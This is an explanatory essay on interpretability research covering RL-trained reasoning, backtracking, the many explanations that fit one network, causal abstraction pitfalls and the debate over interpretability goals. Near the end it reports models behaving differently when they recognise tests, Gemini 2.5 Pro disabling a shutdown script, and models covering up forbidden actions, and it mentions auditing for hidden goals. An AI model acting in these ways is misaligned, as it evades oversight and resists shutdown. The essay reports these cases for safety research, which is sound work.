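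Some of the apparent gain in reasoning comes from better answer formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the same features through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The main changes were in about ten late-layer features, mostly for things like line breaks, operators and the markers around an answer. When answers had to be in the required format, short training raised accuracy from 5% to 17.5%, and steering the original model with the strengthened features gave 19.2%. When answers in any format counted, the scores changed much less.

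### Where backtracking comes from

Reasoning models often stop partway through a problem, write "Wait" and try something else. This behaviour, called backtracking, is one of the clearest differences between them and their base models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes base models as reasoning more linearly, while distilled reasoning models explore alternatives and return to earlier steps.

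Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model distilled from R1 into it. They ran both models on the same written reasoning and computed

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

The best place to measure was 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. At layer 10, adding a direction v taken from the *base* model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as effectively as adding one taken from the reasoning model itself. Adding either direction to the base model at the same layer did not make it backtrack.

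The base model therefore already represents something relevant to backtracking, but only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. The direction doesn't simply promote the word "wait", since the logit lens shows no strong link between the two. It might represent something like uncertainty, though the researchers didn't establish this. The result doesn't fully support either position, because training linked an existing representation to backtracking.

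The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes absent where the model does. Even random noise made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. The experiment covers one distilled model, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces backtracking in the same way. The study of self-checking in gpt-oss doesn't show whether the experts involved had the same role before reasoning training.

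### Solutions the base model almost never finds

To find out whether training creates a new strategy, researchers need to know which strategies the model had before. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model an unfamiliar arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems were easiest to solve forwards from the given number and others backwards from the result. A model that had learned both methods initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. When models had learned only one method, their accuracy levelled off at about 50–60% and they never developed the other.

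Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, got a different result by making the known method too long. Their small transformer learned to shorten strings with rules such as

ae → c
bc → a

The network was then given problems that it couldn't fit within its 256-token limit by applying one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, it began to merge rules. For example, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", which is correct because "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". On the two hardest levels, the original network solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained network could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

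Training only on successful attempts worked less well, and the reason is instructive. Reinforcement learning of the type used here compares several attempts at the same problem, and strengthens or weakens a step in proportion to

share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

Suppose four attempts succeed and four fail, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. Training therefore discourages the shortcut, whereas a model that only imitates successes would copy it.

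Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main test on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, this time asking it to simplify logical circuits. After training, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training, and it applied the merged steps to new variables. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, although it builds them from rules the model already knew. The two studies are compatible because a model in the first could earn more reward by choosing better between known methods, while the model in the second had to shorten them.

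Some evidence suggests that training also creates new representations. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened existing features, but 13 features linked to reasoning became active only later in training. In contrast, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) attributed small models' improvement at Tic-Tac-Toe to better use of cues in the prompt and found no sign of strategic reasoning.

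The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. In the model that Du and colleagues followed, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened within the first 50 steps, when the changes were mostly to format. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 30% to 40.8%. Short experiments will therefore tend to favour the view that little new is learned. The models in these reinforcement learning experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 4 billion or fewer, so it is still unknown how much the largest models would gain from longer training.

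## How far can explanations of the inside be trusted?

A model's answers don't show which procedure produced them. Reading every parameter and activation gives researchers much more evidence, but many explanations can still fit all of it. Researchers have found this in networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

### One network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. They wanted to explain the network in terms of logic gates. For example, it might compute "A or B" and "A and B", and return 1 if the first is true and the second false.

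They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still computed XOR when the rest were deleted, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, so that the labels in one layer always determined the labels in the next. Each circuit could be labeled in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 labelings in all. In the second search, they started from two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and looked for places in the network where the formulas' steps could occur. Both formulas fitted, in 159 places altogether.

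An invented network with two neurons in its first layer shows how one neuron can have two labels. Its later layers add the two neurons' activations and return 1 if the total is between 1.5 and 4.5.

| A | B | Neuron 1 (A + 2B) | Neuron 2 (2A + B) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If we count both neurons as "on" above 1.5, neuron 1 stands for B and neuron 2 for A. The first layer then only copies the inputs, and the later layers do all the logic. But if we count neuron 1 as on above 0.5 and neuron 2 as on above 2.5, neuron 1 stands for "A or B" and neuron 2 for "A and B", so the first layer does most of the logic. Both descriptions fit every number in the table. We can already see everything in this network, so recording more normal runs wouldn't help us choose between them.

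Interventions help us choose between the two descriptions. We can combine neuron 1's value for one input with neuron 2's value for another, which gives 16 combinations. The copying description correctly predicts the output for 14 of them and the other description for 11, so copying is the better account. However, Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test in their second search, and all 159 of the matches they counted passed it perfectly.

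Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Many of these presumably differ only slightly, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

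Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model uses the same parameters for a huge number of tasks, which may reduce the number further, but nobody can run the full search on a language model to check. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

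The test with 16 combinations belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, a network runs an algorithm if we can translate its activations into the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable always has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The share of changes with the predicted effect is called interchange intervention accuracy. In the XOR example, the translation was just a pair of cut-offs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the translation can be as complicated as we like.

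They proved that almost any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes several assumptions, of which two do most of the work:

- The activations at every layer still contain enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.

Under these assumptions the translation can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation and computes the algorithm's variables itself. When a researcher changes a variable, the translation finds an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's new answer. The match is perfect, but it reveals nothing about how the network computes its answers.

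Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such matches in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible non-linear translation, this algorithm perfectly matched language models whose parameters were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the translation must have been doing the task.

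One reply is to allow only linear translations, which pick out directions in the activations. In the experiment, a linear translation became more accurate during training at about the same time as the model learned the task, as a good measure should. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't give a principled reason for the restriction. The linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have done part of the task. There is also evidence that models store some information non-linearly, which a linear translation could miss.

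Another reply is to require the translation to work on new cases. The theorem proves that a perfect translation exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names it hadn't been trained on, as a lookup table would. Test cases therefore need to differ from the training data in a way that matters.

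The theorem undermines most experiments on language models less than it may seem to. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" with the J-lens changes the activation along only two directions, which leaves little room for a hidden lookup table. But even an intervention along a single direction can give misleading results.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Suppose two numbers in a model's residual stream, *x* and *y*, have the values in the first two rows below. Later layers don't use *x*. A positive *y* makes the answer "8" more likely and a negative *y* makes "6" more likely, but *y* is 0 for both animals, so the model gets the number of legs in some other way.

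| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Spider prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Ant prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Ant prompt after patching | 0 | 1 |

A researcher now patches the direction that gives equal weight to *x* and *y*. The sum *x* + *y* is 1 for the spider and −1 for the ant, so the patch adds 1 to both *x* and *y* in the ant run to make the sums match. This makes *y* positive, and the model shifts towards "8".

The direction seems to pass every test because it combines *x* and *y*. The model ignores *x*, but *x* differs between spiders and ants in normal runs. Normally, *y* carries no information about the animal, but patching the direction changes *y*, which changes the answer in the expected way.

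Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about such "dormant pathways". Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that these pathways can lead to false explanations. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model. This is a fair defence for researchers who want to control a model, but it doesn't help those who want to know how the model normally reaches its answer.

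In the example, the mistake is easy to expose because patching *x* alone, *y* alone or the whole activation has no effect. But in a real model the direction has thousands of components, and a researcher may not know how to divide them. Patching whole activations avoids this illusion, but is less informative because it replaces everything at once.

### When other parts compensate

Removing a component can mislead in the opposite way, by making it look unimportant. The rest of the network may respond to the loss. Take two attention heads that both raise the score of "8" (the numbers are again invented):

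| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Head 1 removed | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Head 1 removed, head 2 held at its normal value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing head 1 lowers the total by only 0.7, because head 2 then contributes more. If the researcher holds head 2 at its normal value, removing head 1 lowers the total by 3.0. Both results are correct, but only the second describes how the intact model gets its answer. Head 1 normally supplies most of the total, although the model could do nearly as well without it.

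Wang and colleagues observed this in 2022 when they traced how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. When they removed the heads that normally supply the name, other heads made up for much of the loss.

An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component is unused, because other components can compensate for its removal. A better test is to replace its activations with those from another problem, as researchers did with Coconut's latent vectors. This leaves nothing missing for other components to compensate for, and it should cause wrong answers if the model relies on those activations.

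### Testing an explanation

Several explanations can fit the same data, so an explanation should do more than fit the cases that suggested it. Four tests are especially useful.

An explanation of a model's internal mechanism should predict the model's outputs on new inputs, including its mistakes. For example, if a model does arithmetic by combining a last digit with a rough estimate, we would expect errors of exactly ten.

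An explanation should also predict the effects of new interventions. The attribution graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, correctly implied that replacing the intermediate result 21 with another number would lead to a different answer than replacing 42 with that same number. An explanation that only listed the numbers in the model's activations would not have predicted this.

An explanation of a model's internals should beat simple alternatives. The helix that GPT-J uses to represent numbers is convincing partly because it worked much better than a polynomial with the same number of terms. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done less well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this mostly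 turned out to be false.

Finally, an explanation should cover most of the behaviour it is meant to explain, and this is hard to measure. A common score for an SAE compares the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts text worse, in three conditions:

share recovered = (loss with activations set to zero − loss with the SAE's copy) / (loss with activations set to zero − normal loss)

If a model's loss is normally 2, rises to 2.5 with the SAE's reconstruction, and rises to 12 with the activations set to zero, the SAE recovers 9.5 / 10 = 95% of the loss. But setting activations to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute.

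The field's usual measures each capture only part of this.

| Measure | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit error | Whether a circuit alone gives the model's answers | Many different circuits may pass |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Whether interventions have the predicted effects | The translation may be doing the task |
| Loss recovered | How well the model works with an SAE's copy | Whether the features explain anything |
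| Auditing games | Whether researchers can find a goal that others have trained into a model | Goals and mechanisms that nobody planted |

Auditing games come closest to a test of understanding, because researchers look for a model's hidden goal without knowing it in advance and can compare different methods. But they can find the goal without knowing how the model computes anything, so success is little evidence for a detailed account of its reasoning.

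### What should the field aim for?

These difficulties have contributed to a debate about whether researchers should still try to understand models completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case for an ambitious goal. He writes that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own creations, and that this is nearly unprecedented in the history of technology. He wants interpretability to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Another reason to aim for a complete understanding is that a partial explanation could miss something important.

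In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up this goal in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability, in large part because of their own experience with SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved the standard scores, but couldn't tell what a better score meant for understanding a model. They learned more from trying to apply SAEs, which suggested that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that simpler methods often work better when researchers know what they want to find.

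One of their examples is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than ordinary steering, and the researchers didn't need a full account of how the model recognised a test.

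The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and chooses a measurable proxy task. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its chain of thought and traced the behavior to ambiguity about which of two instructions took priority. Once the prompt specified the priority, the model always allowed the shutdown.

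A stand-in task can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching models that openly plan to lie, but misses more careful deception. A commenter on the post objects that deep discoveries usually can't be planned. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. For questions about mechanism, following curiosity and working on a set task overlap, because the team also counts testing a hypothesis with a falsifiable prediction as a suitable task.

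Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly because of recent developments in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the chain of thought may catch less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team still does basic research, but increasingly describes models at higher levels than individual components. This makes sense if the question is whether a model knew it was breaking a rule, since a complete description of its components might not answer that.

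Others have become more optimistic about the original goal. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own, without an SAE to untangle them. A neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, and many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. According to Cammarata, the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

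Cammarata's main evidence is a set of retrained image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original model, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret. In models of the same size, retrained on the same data with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, whereas the superposition theory would predict neurons that combine unrelated concepts.

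In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Some neurons that seem to have several jobs may have started with one and extended it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

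Reactions to the Goodfire essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

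Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because what each neuron does is only a small part of how a model works. Someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how thousands of them combine to solve an equation. In the XOR example, we know exactly what each neuron computes but can still describe the procedure in two ways. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons instead of an SAE's imperfect copy. They would lose less of the computation, but they would still have to test competing accounts of it.
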